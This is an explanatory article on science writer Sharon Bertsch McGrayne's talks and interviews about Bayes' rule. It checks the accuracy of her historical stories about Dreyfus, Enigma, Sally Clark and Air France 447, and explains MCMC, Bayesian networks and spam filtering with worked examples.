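# Sharon Bertsch McGrayne's talks and interviews on Bayes' rule

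## Who is Sharon Bertsch McGrayne, and where did she speak about Bayes' rule?

Sharon Bertsch McGrayne, born around 1942, is an American science writer. Her 2011 book *The Theory That Would Not Die* tells the history of Bayes' rule for readers without a mathematical background. Bayes' rule, or Bayes' theorem, is the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis when new evidence arrives. In the years after the book came out, McGrayne spoke about the rule to software engineers, actuaries, physicists, statisticians, schoolteachers and forensic scientists.

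Before writing about Bayes' rule, McGrayne spent fifteen years as a reporter for Scripps-Howard, Gannett, Crain's and other papers in New Jersey, Michigan and Tennessee, according to her *CV*. She covered taxation, labor and state government as well as science. She then wrote and edited physics articles for the Encyclopaedia Britannica, several of them with her husband, the physicist George F. Bertsch. Her first book on scientists, *Nobel Prize Women in Science* (1993), dealt with the discrimination that leading women researchers faced. *Prometheans in the Lab* (2001) was about chemists whose work changed industry and the environment. In *Biography*, McGrayne says she is interested in the connection between social issues and scientific progress, and her book on Bayes' rule is more about that connection than about mathematics.

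In a press release, Cision's *The Theory That Would Not Die*, Yale University Press set the publication date at May 10, 2011 and promoted the book as the first account of Bayes' rule for general readers. McGrayne said in ISHI's *Bayes' Rule*, a video interview for the International Symposium on Human Identification, that she had set out to write her next book about Bayesian methods in biology. It became *A Lab of One's Own* (2020), a memoir of sexism in science written with the microbiologist Rita Colwell.

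In the same interview she said that she starts every talk with some "truth in advertising" by saying she is not a statistician, a scientist or a mathematician. In a comment under *link google talks author lectures about the history of bayes* on LessWrong, a website about reasoning, someone who watched her Google talk reported that she similarly described herself as a journalist who was not very good at math or statistics.

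The disclaimer affects how much weight her statements can bear. On the mathematics, she is reporting what she read in the original papers and what statisticians told her. She told ISHI that some refused to help, and that one man screamed into the telephone so loudly that she held the receiver at arm's length. Chance's *Book Reviews 25.1* mentions a lunch in a Paris café where the reviewer heard about the considerable support she got from the eminent statisticians Dennis Lindley and Persi Diaconis, and from Bernard Bru.

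### The rule and the quarrel over it

McGrayne likes to point out that the theorem is shorter than the title of her book. When the writer Bill Bryson called it "very complex" in a speech, she corrected him in a comment under Doing Bayesian Data Analysis' *Some videos about the history of Bayes' rule* (2012): it is a simple one-liner. Write H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence, and the line is

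P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before the new evidence is considered. P(H | E) is the *posterior*, its probability afterwards. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of seeing it, whether the hypothesis is true or false. *Essay on Bayes* derives the same formula from a puzzle about which channel a molecule of salt came from, and presents it as one that any reasonably educated person could write down using school algebra.

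Medical testing shows what Bayes' rule does. Suppose a condition affects 1% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases but also flags 9% of healthy people. Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the condition, and the test catches 90 of them. It also flags 891 of the 9,900 healthy people. So 981 people test positive, but only 90 of them, about 9%, are ill. Most people guess far higher because they look at the 90% detection rate and forget how rare the condition is.

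A quicker way to do this sum is closer to how McGrayne explains the rule aloud. She told ISHI that you assign a probability to your initial belief and then "multiply it over and over again" with each new piece of evidence. Strictly, you multiply the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here that ratio is 90% divided by 9%, or 10. The starting odds are 1 to 99, so a positive test makes them 10 to 99, which is again about 9%. A second positive result, if its errors are independent of the first test's, brings the odds to 100 to 99, just over an even chance.

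Nobody disputes this arithmetic, and the controversy over the theorem was about the prior. The biostatistician Scott Zeger (2012), in a review of the book also titled *The Theory That Would Not Die*, calls the theorem incontrovertible but notes that the controversy has lasted more than 200 years.

The prior in the medical example is uncontroversial because someone can count how many people have the condition. But a particular airliner came to rest on the seabed only once, so there is nothing to count. *Frequentism* is the view that a probability is the long-run frequency of an event, not a degree of belief, so a frequentist won't assign a probability to the airliner's position. A Bayesian will assign one to each patch of seabed, as a measure of how strongly the evidence so far supports it.

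This led to the first of the two old objections, that the method starts from a guess. McGrayne told ISHI that Bayes used that word, and that 19th-century scientists, who had come to believe that science must be objective, found it appalling. They called the method "ignorance coined into science" and compared it to astrology and alchemy. The complaint is serious because two people can apply the same correct formula to the same data and get different answers if they started with different opinions.

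The second objection concerns what to do when you have no initial opinion. McGrayne says Bayes advised calling it 50/50. In the medical test, someone who doesn't know how common the condition is, and so starts at even odds, will move to 10 to 1 after a positive result and conclude that the patient is 91% likely to be ill. The true figure is 9%. Equal odds are also less neutral than they look, because they depend on how you list the possibilities. For a ball of unknown color, they make red 50% likely if the options are red and not red, but 33% likely if the options are red, blue and green.

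Bayesians usually reply that the prior matters less as evidence accumulates. After three independent positive tests, the person who started at 1% has reached 91% and the one who started at 50% has reached 99.9%, so they now agree that the patient is probably ill. This helps much less when there is little evidence, as in the cases McGrayne likes best, where people had to decide quickly on scanty information. She defends them on practical grounds. She told ISHI that they could not wait for all the knowledge in the world to accumulate, and that Bayes let them make do with what they had. She added that statisticians today pick whichever method suits the problem.

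### The talks and interviews

*Talks and Articles*, the list on McGrayne's website, begins at Town Hall in Seattle on May 9, 2011, the day before the official publication date, and runs to November 2016. The table gives the main appearances on Bayes' rule from that list and some others not on the list.

| Date | Host | Audience | Published record |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1 and July 25, 2011 | Google, Mountain View and New York | Google staff | One video, with a description |
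| Summer 2011 | *Skeptically Speaking*, no. 124 | Podcast listeners | Podcast episode |
| October 17, 2011 | Carnegie Mellon University | University lecture series | Entry in her list |
| October 21, 2011 | NIST, Gaithersburg | Staff and sponsored visitors | Abstract; NIST videotaped its colloquia |
| February 2012 | Microsoft Research | Microsoft researchers | Abstract on Microsoft's website |
| Early 2012 | CHANCE magazine | Readers interested in statistics | Interview, in full for members only |
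| September 6, 2013 | Learned Society of Wales, Cardiff | Society members and guests | Full text |
| October 3, 2019 | Ohio State University | Psychology department | Flyer with abstract |
| 2020 or later | ISHI | Forensic scientists | Abstract; interview with transcript |

McGrayne also lists an earlier appearance on *Skeptically Speaking* in March 2010, more than a year before the book came out.

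McGrayne's busiest stretch was October 2011. On the 16th she spoke in New York at the Singularity Summit, the annual meeting of an institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The next day she was at Carnegie Mellon, where the statistician Robert Kass introduced her. On the 20th she visited the firm Metron in Virginia, and on the 21st she gave two talks, one at George Washington University and one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. Visitors to NIST needed an employee to sponsor them, according to its announcement, *Why (and How) Bayes' Rule Rules* (2011). In *Why (and how) Bayes' Rule Rules, talk by Sharon Bertsch McGrayne*, a forum user called Wonderist recommended the NIST talk to an atheist website as a "non-math lecture" and a good introduction for beginners.

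McGrayne's list dates her Microsoft talk February 22, 2011, but the year is almost certainly a slip for 2012. The 2011 date is before her book came out, and the entry falls between ones for December 2011 and March 2012. The talk's abstract, *Bayes' Rule*, mentions the drones over Osama bin Laden's compound, which became news only in May 2011, and the speaker's biography beside it includes her Carnegie Mellon and George Washington lectures from October 2011. On her blog, the note about the visit comes just before one about the CHANCE interview, which appeared early in 2012.

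CHANCE, the American Statistical Association's magazine for general readers, made the interview with McGrayne its cover story. The editors were the best equipped of her interviewers to press her on the statistics. In *CHANCE features Theory/Die*, McGrayne recalls that they questioned her in Paris, Maryland and Washington and by email, and asked what she thought of the book's critics on Amazon. In their introduction to the interview, *Sharon Bertsch McGrayne Answers Questions About 'The Theory That Would Not Die'*, the editors praise the book as a history "told without formulas" and concede that it is far from exhaustive.

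In 2012 she also spoke to the teachers who grade the Advanced Placement statistics exam and to the Society of Actuaries. In 2013, the 250th anniversary of the first reading of Bayes' paper at the Royal Society, she gave a plenary lecture at the Royal Statistical Society's conference in Newcastle, the Cardiff lecture two days later, and the after-dinner speech at a Bayesian workshop at Duke University in December. Later audiences included nuclear physicists in Seattle in 2016 and psychologists at Ohio State in 2019. The flyer for the Ohio State talk, Ohio State University's *Bayes' Rule* (2019), gives her title as "An underground theory that took over the world". Her latest appearance in the table is the one at ISHI, where she took part remotely and mentioned that the Colwell memoir was already out in paperback.

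McGrayne adapted her opening to each audience. At Microsoft she began with spam filters. In Cardiff she spoke about Richard Price, the Welsh clergyman who rescued Bayes' paper. *A Tale of Two Friends*, the Learned Society of Wales' summary of that lecture, says the theorem ought to be called the Bayes-Price rule. In Kyoto, ten days after Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in March 2014, she asked whether Bayes' rule could help find it. For forensic scientists she chose two trials, described in *Bayes' Rule*, her ISHI abstract. In one, the rule helped to free an innocent prisoner, and in the other, bad statistics led to disaster. The rest of her story stayed much the same for a decade: academic statisticians shunned the rule while practical people used it quietly, and then almost overnight everyone used it.

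### The Google talk

The Google recording belongs to Authors@Google, a series in which the company invited writers to speak to its employees. It is unclear which of her two visits the recording shows. McGrayne placed the YouTube link between her entries for Mountain View on July 1 and New York on July 25, so it could belong to either. A reading list by the Center for Evidence-Based Management (CEBMa) dates the video to August 2011, after both visits. Doing Bayesian Data Analysis posted a 32-minute video of McGrayne in April 2012, but the post does not name the occasion.

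The published description, *Authors@Google*, outlines a history in four stages. An amateur mathematician discovers the rule in the 1740s. The French scientist Pierre Simon Laplace develops it into roughly its modern form. Respected statisticians then make it taboo for 150 years, while practitioners keep using it in emergencies, such as breaking Germany's Enigma code. Finally, off-the-shelf computing in the 1980s helps the rule spread to uses ranging from DNA decoding to Homeland Security.

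Much of that wording is publicity copy. The phrases "an elegant statement about learning from experience" and "subjectivity run amok" appear word for word in Yale's press release, so the description is better evidence of what the book covers than of what McGrayne said in her talk. The LessWrong commenter who had watched the recording does support the general outline, describing both the book and the video as more a history of the theory than an explanation of how to use it.

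## What history of Bayes' rule does she tell, and is it accurate?

McGrayne told ISHI that the split between academics who shunned Bayes' rule and practical people who used it lasted more than a hundred years. Her examples of the practical people included actuaries setting next year's insurance premiums, lawyers arguing paternity suits before DNA tests existed, and armies aiming artillery.

McGrayne's general account is largely accurate for the middle of the 20th century. Her individual stories are less reliable, and most of the errors make Bayes' rule look more decisive than it was.

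### The taboo

McGrayne sets out the argument most compactly in "The Theory That Never Died", a 2015 article for Mètode, a University of Valencia science journal. She casts Ronald Fisher, the English statistician and geneticist whose methods dominated the field from the 1920s, as the villain. Fisher had exact records of fertilizer on farm plots and pedigrees for thousands of mice, so he had little need for a method that is most useful when data are scarce. He wrote that the rule "must be wholly rejected". After World War II, McGrayne says, the statistician Jack Good spoke about Bayesian methods at the Royal Statistical Society, and the next speaker began, "After that nonsense". At a party in the 1960s, a guest told a Bayesian's nine-year-old son that his father was deeply deluded.

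Other statisticians confirm the hostility. Gelman and Robert (2018) take the title of *Not only defended but also applied* from William Feller's 1950 probability textbook, in which Feller claimed that modern statistical tests, unlike Bayes' rule, could be put to practical use. They also quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who as a student in 1946 couldn't see why the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys defended Bayesian methods at such length in his *Theory of Probability*. Jaynes understood only when he read Feller. But Gelman and Robert, who are Bayesians, add that Bayesian inference was an undeveloped subfield in 1950 and that Feller knew only its weaker ideas. Some of the hostility that McGrayne calls taboo was therefore probably due to ignorance of Bayesian methods.

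The taboo was also shorter than the 150 years given in the description of her Google talk. James Guszcza and Thomas Herzog, who reviewed the book for the actuaries' magazine *Contingencies* in 2011, say that theorists before Fisher mostly accepted the rule grudgingly, for lack of an alternative. McGrayne likewise writes in her article that Fisher and others moved from "tepid toleration to outright hostility" in the 1920s and 1930s. By that account, the taboo lasted about 65 years, from Fisher's 1925 textbook to the spread of Bayesian computing around 1990.

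The secrecy in McGrayne's history had two causes. Governments classified Turing's codebreaking and the US Navy's submarine hunts because they were military secrets, and would have done so whatever statistics they involved. Fewer people in her history hid the name of Bayes to protect their reputations. The Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann, who visited Berkeley in the 1950s, found it "kind of dangerous" to defend Bayes and invented neutral terms for the same methods. John Tukey, who forecast elections for NBC, may have had the same motive, though Zeger describes McGrayne's account of it as speculation.

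Others used Bayes' rule openly. Jeffreys published his treatise in 1939. In 1950 the actuary Arthur Bailey read a paper with Bayes' rule in its title to the Casualty Actuarial Society, and Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, praised it.

### Bayes, Price or Laplace?

McGrayne gives different answers about who deserves credit for the rule. In her Cardiff lecture, she favored "Bayes-Price", according to the Learned Society of Wales's summary. In *Mètode*, she suggests "Bayes-Price-Laplace", then says that by rights it should still be Laplace's rule. Her book credits Laplace with most of the work. When CHANCE put Laplace, Bayes and Jeffreys on its cover, she wrote on her blog that Laplace was front and center, "where he should be".

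The historian Stephen Stigler (2018), in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, uses the Royal Society's minutes to separate Bayes's contributions from Price's. The minutes list a letter from Price, a 34-page dissertation by Bayes and a 20-page appendix by Price. Price therefore wrote about half of the published essay, but the theory was all Bayes's.

Bayes's problem was to estimate the unknown probability x of an event that has happened p times and failed q times. He began by treating every value of x between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance that x lies between a and b is then

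∫ₐᵇ xᵖ(1 − x)ᑫ dx / ∫₀¹ xᵖ(1 − x)ᑫ dx

Bayes spread his belief evenly over all possible values of x and gave an argument for doing so, which is more careful than the "just say 50/50" in McGrayne's interview.

Bayes gave no numerical examples, but Price supplied some. If an event has happened once and never failed to happen, the formula gives odds of 3 to 1 that its probability is more than one half. The odds are 7 to 1 after two successes and 15 to 1 after three. Stigler calls Price the first person to apply the theory.

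McGrayne says Price thought the theorem could help prove the existence of God, and his covering letter does mention that argument. Stigler thinks Price had a more specific target, David Hume, who had argued that long experience of nature's regularity outweighs any report of a miracle. In 1767 Price imagined a tide that had come in on schedule a million times, and used Bayes's formula to show that it still had an appreciable chance of failing one day.

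"Bayes-Price" is therefore a fair name for the essay, but it gives Bayes and Price too much credit for the rule. It leaves out Laplace, who found the principle independently in 1774 and gave it the general form people use now.

### Did Bayes' rule free Dreyfus?

McGrayne's version of the Dreyfus affair is the least accurate of her main stories. She told ISHI that Dreyfus was one of the top generals in the French army and was falsely accused of forging a document and getting it to the enemy. In her account, his lawyer consulted France's leading mathematician, who wrote to the court that Bayes' rule was the only sensible way to update a hypothesis with new evidence. She said the courtroom erupted into cheers and Dreyfus was pardoned a few weeks later.

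The law professor D. H. Kaye (2007) recounts the case in *Revisiting Dreyfus*. In 1894 a court-martial convicted Captain Dreyfus of passing military secrets to Germany and sent him to Devil's Island. France's highest court threw out that verdict, and a second court-martial tried him at Rennes in 1899. That court received the letter from the mathematician Henri Poincaré and convicted Dreyfus again. The public reacted so badly that the president pardoned him within two weeks. The highest court annulled the second conviction in 1906.

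McGrayne leaves out Dreyfus's second conviction, which makes it seem that the letter won the case. The forgery charge in her account is probably a garbled memory of a claim by Alphonse Bertillon, the Paris police expert, that Dreyfus had written the incriminating note to look like a forgery of his own handwriting.

Kaye reports that Poincaré attacked Bertillon's analysis in his 1899 letter. Poincaré identified "colossal errors" in it and said that no unprejudiced person with a scientific education could find merit in it. Nothing Kaye reports from the letter recommends Bayes' rule to the court.

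One online critic disputed the story by quoting a different document, a 1904 report that Poincaré wrote with two colleagues for the highest court. The report came five years after the pardon, so it can't have helped to win it, but it is still the better guide to what Poincaré thought about Bayes' rule in court.

Bertillon had found four coincidences among the 26 beginnings and endings of repeated words. He gave each a probability of 0.2 and multiplied to get 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. In *Report of the Experts*, Darboux, Appel and Poincaré (1904) pointed out that this is the probability of four coincidences in four chances. For 26 chances they put it at about 0.7. (The exact figure for four or more is 0.79.)

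They then used urns to explain what a proper calculation would need. Suppose one urn holds 90 white balls and 10 black, and another holds the reverse. If you pick an urn at random and draw a white ball, the probability that it came from the mostly white urn is 90%. If there are ten mostly white urns and one mostly black, the probability that it came from a mostly white urn rises to about 99%. The answer therefore depends on the prior, and in a criminal case, they wrote, the prior consists of "moral elements" that cannot be calculated at all. They quoted with approval the philosopher Auguste Comte's remark that applying probability to the moral sciences was the scandal of mathematics.

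The critic has a good case on that evidence. But the experts also said they could still report how much a coincidence had multiplied the odds of forgery. That number is the likelihood ratio, which many forensic scientists now report, leaving the prior to the court. McGrayne told an audience of forensic scientists that Bayes' rule had won over a courtroom, when she could have told them that Poincaré and his colleagues had described this practice in 1904.

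The story has spread all the same. Guszcza and Herzog repeat that Poincaré used Bayesian inference to help free Dreyfus.

### Enigma

McGrayne is right that Turing used Bayesian reasoning against German naval messages, but she mixes it up with another technique when describing it. She told ISHI about German weather reports that repeated the same words night after night, which let codebreakers guess part of the original text. Those guesses were mainly used in the *bombe*, an electromechanical machine that eliminated Enigma settings by finding logical contradictions, which doesn't require weighing probabilities.

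The Bayesian part, called *Banburismus*, reduced the number of settings the bombe had to test. A naval Enigma operator chose three wheels in order from a set of eight, which gives 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 arrangements. To narrow these down, the codebreakers slid one encrypted message along another and counted the places where the letters matched. When the messages were aligned at the same machine position, about one letter in 17 matched, because German uses some letters much more than others. At a wrong alignment, about one in 26 matched.

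Each match therefore multiplied the odds in favor of the alignment by 26/17, or about 1.53, and each mismatch multiplied them by about 0.98. Ten matches in a hundred letters raised those odds about tenfold. Turing invented a unit for adding up such scores. On a good day, the correct alignments reduced the possible wheel arrangements from 336 to around 20.

The ISHI version leaves out the Polish codebreakers. Marian Rejewski worked out the wiring of the German army's Enigma in 1932. He and his colleagues Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski read its traffic for years, and in July 1939 the Poles gave their methods and replica machines to Britain and France. The Polish methods relied mostly on algebra and on weaknesses in German procedure. Turing still had to solve the harder naval system, but he could build on the Polish work, and he had help from key lists and code books that the Royal Navy captured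 from German vessels in 1941.

McGrayne's boldest claim is that once Turing could read U-boat messages within an hour, Bletchley Park rerouted the convoys and "not a one was attacked during that time". Rerouting did save many ships, and losses fell sharply in the summer of 1941. But in September 1941, while Bletchley was reading their messages, U-boats caught convoy SC 42 off Greenland and sank about 16 ships. In February 1942 the U-boats added a fourth wheel to their Enigma machines, and for ten months the British could not read most of their Atlantic messages.

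### Sally Clark

Sally Clark was an English solicitor whose two baby sons died suddenly, at 11 weeks and 8 weeks old. A jury convicted her of murder in 1999 after the pediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of two such natural deaths was 1 in 73 million.

Meadow started from an estimate that one baby in 8,543 dies of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS, or cot death) in affluent, non-smoking families like the Clarks. He squared this to get a chance of about one in 73 million for two such deaths. Squaring is correct only if a second death is equally likely whether or not there has been a first. McGrayne explained the mistake correctly to ISHI, saying that shared genes or surroundings can make a second death in the same family more likely.

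She said that Bayes would have brought this out. But any competent statistician, including a frequentist, would object to the squaring. Bayes' rule adds a second objection, which would apply even if the 1 in 73 million were right. Two natural deaths in one family are very rare, but so are two murders, and once both babies are dead, you have to compare the probabilities of those two explanations.

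The mathematician Ray Hill made that comparison. He estimated that single cot deaths outnumber single infant murders by about 17 to 1, and that double cot deaths outnumber double murders by between 4.5 and 9 to 1. On those estimates, the probability that two such deaths were natural, before considering any medical evidence, was about 82% to 90%. Hill's figures are rough, because double murders are rare and some deaths are misclassified. But they favor innocence, whereas many people would take "1 in 73 million" to mean that guilt was nearly certain.

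McGrayne told ISHI that the court in Clark's case said Bayes did not belong in the courtroom. That ruling came from Denis Adams's appeals in the 1990s, where judges objected to jurors using the theorem to weigh DNA evidence. She is right that medical evidence freed Clark. In 2003 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions because a pathologist had not disclosed test results showing a bacterial infection in the second baby, though the judges added that the statistics alone would probably have been enough to quash them. Clark died in 2007, four years after her release, though McGrayne said three.

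ISHI's introduction to the interview gets the case backwards by saying that lawyers used Bayes to free mothers like Clark. McGrayne did not make that claim.

### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, with 228 people on board. McGrayne wrote on her blog that after a fruitless two-year search, Bayes' rule gave the most probable location, and searchers found the wreck there within a week.

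The method goes back to the US Navy's hunts in the 1960s for a hydrogen bomb lost off Palomares in Spain and for the submarine *Scorpion*. You divide the seabed into cells and give each one a prior probability of holding the wreck. You also estimate the chance that searching a cell would find the wreck if it were there. You search the most promising cells first and update the probabilities after each failed search.

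Suppose a cell has a 30% chance of holding the wreck, and a search of it would succeed 90% of the time. There are two ways to find nothing. The wreck may be elsewhere, with probability 70%, or it may be in the cell and the searchers miss it, with probability 30% × 10% = 3%. The total is 73%, so after a failed search the cell's probability is

3 / 73 ≈ 4%

Every other cell becomes more likely by a factor of 1/0.73, or about 1.37. A cell that started at 10% is now at nearly 14%.

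Metron, the Virginia firm that McGrayne visited in October 2011, did this for the French accident investigators, and its analysts described the work in *Statistical Science* in 2014. The plane's last reported position limited the wreck to a circle with a radius of 40 nautical miles. For the prior, the analysts gave roughly equal weight to three sources: an even spread of probability over the circle, data on how far other aircraft had traveled before crashing, and calculations of where the floating bodies and debris had drifted from. They then lowered the probability of areas that ships had already searched in 2009 and 2010. Searchers found the wreck on April 3, 2011, about a week into the new search.

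McGrayne's summary is broadly accurate, but she leaves out the most instructive part. In 2009 ships listened for the beacons on the flight recorders and heard nothing, even though they passed close to the wreck. That silence was strong evidence against the area if the beacons worked, but no evidence if they had failed, in which case a cell with a 30% probability would have stayed at 30%. The analysts therefore had to question whether the beacons had worked before applying Bayes' rule. They drew a second map assuming that both had failed, and the wreck lay in a high-probability part of it.

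It is also hard to know how much time the method saved, because the wreck was only about 6.5 nautical miles from the last reported position. A simple search working outward from there would have covered that area fairly early.

### What statisticians made of her

While McGrayne was writing the book, some statisticians treated her as a participant in the dispute over Bayes' rule. The man who screamed at her over the phone called the subject "stupid" and "dangerous" and predicted that her book would be too. When he paused, she thanked him for his help and said goodbye.

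Most of the profession was friendly to the book. Christian Robert, the French Bayesian who had lunch with McGrayne in Paris, wrote in *Chance* that his copy had arrived late, presumably because Yale had underestimated the book's "phenomenal success". The magazine's editors, introducing their interview with her, described each story as representative of many others just as gripping. In *Physics Today*, Zeger accepted her account of academic opposition and called the effect of that opposition "stultifying". McGrayne later helped edit "Big Bayes Stories", a collection of Bayesian case studies in the same issue of *Statistical Science* as the Air France paper.

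The physicist Anton Garrett made the sharpest criticism from the Bayesian side in *Guest Post* (Anton, 2011), published on an astronomer's blog. He complained that McGrayne "does not really understand what probability IS". He wrote that she says Bayesian methods work better in practice but never asks why. She leaves out Richard Cox, who argued that any consistent way of reasoning with degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability, and mentions Jaynes only in passing. Garrett was still glad he had bought the book, because of its "superb anecdotes" about the people involved up to about 1960.

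Robert Hayden, who taught statistics for 20 years, reviewed the book for the Mathematical Association of America in 2012. He thought the research was good and the technical errors were minor. He was mainly frustrated that McGrayne often doesn't make clear whether "Bayes" in a given story means the theorem itself, the use of a subjective prior, or the assumption that all possibilities start out equally likely.

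The same objection applies to her talks. Turing's codebreakers counted matching letters, and their likelihood ratios came from known letter frequencies. In the Air France search, Metron's analysts had to choose how much weight to give three accounts of the crash. Fisher criticized priors that had no data behind them, so the Air France search is a much better answer to him than the Enigma story.

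## What did she say about computers and artificial intelligence?

McGrayne made two seemingly contradictory claims about computing. She told ISHI that Bayes' rule triumphed "overnight" once people had cheap desktop computers, free software and Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). Nobody changed their philosophy, she said, "it just worked". But when Bill Bryson described the theorem as pointless until powerful computers came along, she called that his most serious misreading of the history. In a comment under the videos at Doing Bayesian Data Analysis, she replied that Turing and others in Britain, France, Russia and the United States had used Bayes with pencil and paper.

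She is right both times, because the problems were different. Weighing one hypothesis against another takes little arithmetic, and people did it by hand for two centuries. Hand calculation fails when the hypothesis contains many unknown quantities, such as the true death rates at fifty hospitals.

In Mètode, McGrayne wrote that Turing used Bayes to build the Colossi, Britain's wartime codebreaking computers, but the engineer Tommy Flowers designed and built them. Her reply to Bryson is closer to the truth, because she claims only that elements of Turing's paper methods went into the machines.

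### What MCMC does

The difficulty is calculating P(E), the denominator of the formula. You have to take every possible combination of values for the unknowns, multiply its prior by the probability of the evidence given those values, and add up the results. One unknown with 100 possible values needs 100 multiplications. Ten such unknowns need 100¹⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion a second about 3,000 years.

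*Computing Bayes* (Martin, Frazier and Robert, 2022) explains that even with a single unknown, Bayes could calculate his integral exactly only when there were few successes or few failures. Otherwise he had to settle for upper and lower bounds. McGrayne writes in Mètode that Bayes did not believe in his theorem enough to publish it. Martin and colleagues, citing Stigler, mention another possible reason, which is that Bayes may have held back because he couldn't get an accurate enough answer. Laplace found a good approximation in 1774, but it needs plenty of data.

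MCMC gets around P(E) altogether. The original version, which physicists at Los Alamos published in 1953, works like this:

1. Start with any guess at all the unknowns.
2. Propose a small random change to it.
3. Multiply prior by likelihood for the new guess and for the old one, and divide the first result by the second. P(E) is the same for both, so it cancels.
4. If the new guess is more probable, move to it. If it is only a third as probable, move with probability one third, and otherwise stay put.
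5. Record where you are and repeat, thousands of times.

Suppose there are only two possible guesses, A and B, and A is three times as probable as B. The chain always accepts a move from B to A but accepts only a third of the moves from A to B. In the long run it spends three quarters of its time at A, so A's posterior probability is 75%.

Statisticians adopted a variant called Gibbs sampling. As *Heckerthoughts* (Heckerman, 2023) describes it, you give every variable a random value, then repeatedly redraw each one in turn, using the current values of the variables it depends on. This breaks a problem with hundreds of unknowns into a long series of problems with one unknown each.

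MCMC gives approximate answers, and a chain that gets stuck in one region can miss another. It also still needs a prior, so it didn't answer Fisher's objection. That fits McGrayne's remark that nobody changed their philosophy. The method's success explains why people adopted it but not why they should believe its answers, which is why some readers felt cheated. A commenter in the LessWrong thread on her Google talk complained that her book never gives a satisfying reason why Bayesian reasoning became acceptable.

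### When did the change come?

McGrayne's dates vary. The published description of her Google talk, *Authors@Google*, puts the arrival of off-the-shelf computing in the 1980s. She told ISHI that the game changed in the late 1990s, and in Mètode she wrote "during the 1990s".

The Mètode date is the most accurate. Robert and Casella (2008), in *A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, think all the pieces of the method were in place by the mid-1980s, but that mainstream statisticians only recognized their potential in 1990, when Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith published a paper on Gibbs sampling. Both had heard Smith lecture on the method in Quebec in June 1989 and still remembered the shock. The free program BUGS followed by 1991. *From EM to Data Augmentation* (2011) likewise treats the 1990 paper as the end of the method's emergence and the start of its spread. So the 1980s is right for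 when the pieces were in place, but the late 1990s is several years too late for when mainstream statisticians recognized their potential.

Cheap computers did much to spread Bayesian methods. In 1953 the Los Alamos team ran at most 80 rounds of their algorithm, which took four to five hours on one of the few computers in the world. People with enough money could do Bayesian computing well before 1990. McGrayne herself gives the example of the US submarine commander John Nicholson, who used it in the 1970s to predict the routes of Soviet submarines.

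But Robert and Casella also blame statisticians' unfamiliarity with Markov chains and their reluctance to trust the method. Martin Tanner and Wing Hung Wong published essentially the same ingredients in 1987, but had much less influence. Gelfand and Smith had more, partly because they and their colleagues followed up with a series of worked applications.

### Stanford, Microsoft and Bill Gates

McGrayne touched on the dispute over probability within artificial intelligence when she visited Microsoft Research in 2012. In the notes on her blog, she traced spam filters back to the U-boat war, recalled Stanford's indifference to probability in the late 1980s, and asked whether Bill Gates was a Bayesian.

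On Stanford, "indifference" is too mild. David Heckerman, who later worked on Microsoft's spam filter, joined the university's AI program in the early 1980s and was surprised to hear, "very clearly", that probability was not a good measure of uncertainty. His teachers preferred *certainty factors*, numbers from −1 to 1 attached to the if-then rules of medical diagnosis programs. In 1985 Heckerman noticed that a certainty factor could be a likelihood ratio in disguise. If the ratio is λ, the formula

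(λ − 1) / (λ + 1)

turns it into a number between −1 and 1 that behaves almost exactly as certainty factors were supposed to.

The practical objection to probability was that it needed too many numbers. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations, too many for any expert to assess. The solution was the *Bayesian network*, a diagram with arrows only between variables that directly affect each other, so the expert supplies probabilities only for those links. Heckerman and his colleagues used one to diagnose more than 60 lymph node diseases. He dates the acceptance of probability in AI to the half-dozen years after he arrived, so McGrayne's "late 1980s" falls at the end of the resistance.

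This revolution was separate from MCMC and came earlier, which is another reason the 1980s date in the Google description isn't simply a mistake.

In *Improbable Inspiration*, a Los Angeles Times article, Helm (1996) reports that when Steve Ballmer worried about a costly plan for an online entertainment service, Gates answered that Microsoft's competitive advantage was its expertise in Bayesian networks. Gates was certainly enthusiastic about the technology, but the article doesn't show whether he thought of probability as a degree of belief.

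### Do spam filters descend from the U-boat war?

The arithmetic is the same. Suppose 40% of all mail is spam, and a word appears in 20% of spam and 1% of other mail. Out of 1,000 messages, 400 are spam, and 80 of those contain the word. Of the other 600, 6 contain it. So the probability that a message with the word is spam is 80/86, or about 93%.

The likelihood ratio here is 20. Turing would have scored it in *bans*, a unit he named after the town of Banbury. One ban multiplies the odds by ten, so a ratio of 20 is log₁₀ 20, or about 1.3 bans (13 *decibans*). The starting odds of 40 to 60 are about −1.8 decibans, so the total is 11.2 decibans.

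In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper not published in typeset form until decades later, Turing (2015) does the same calculation for a man who may have died of heart failure, using statistics he acknowledges are made up. The man died in bed (4.3 decibans), his father had died of heart failure (3.8), and his bedroom was on the ground floor (10). Turing adds these up, subtracts 6 because only one man in five dies of heart failure, and gets 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1.

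Adding scores like this is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent once you know which hypothesis is true. Turing states this assumption and admits that it is "not quite correct" but useful when he applies it to letters in a cipher. A spam filter that makes the same assumption about words is called a *naive Bayes* classifier. The assumption is naive because a message containing "free" is also more likely to contain "money".

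Microsoft's researchers described such a filter in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998). Besides words, it used clues such as punctuation and the sender's type of address. It discarded a message only if the probability of junk was above 99.9%, because losing a real letter is much worse than reading an advertisement. That threshold is about 30 decibans, so the message in the example would need another 19 to reach it. In a week of one user's mail, the filter caught 36 of 45 junk messages and wrongly discarded 3 of 177 others. One of those three was spam that someone had forwarded with a comment.

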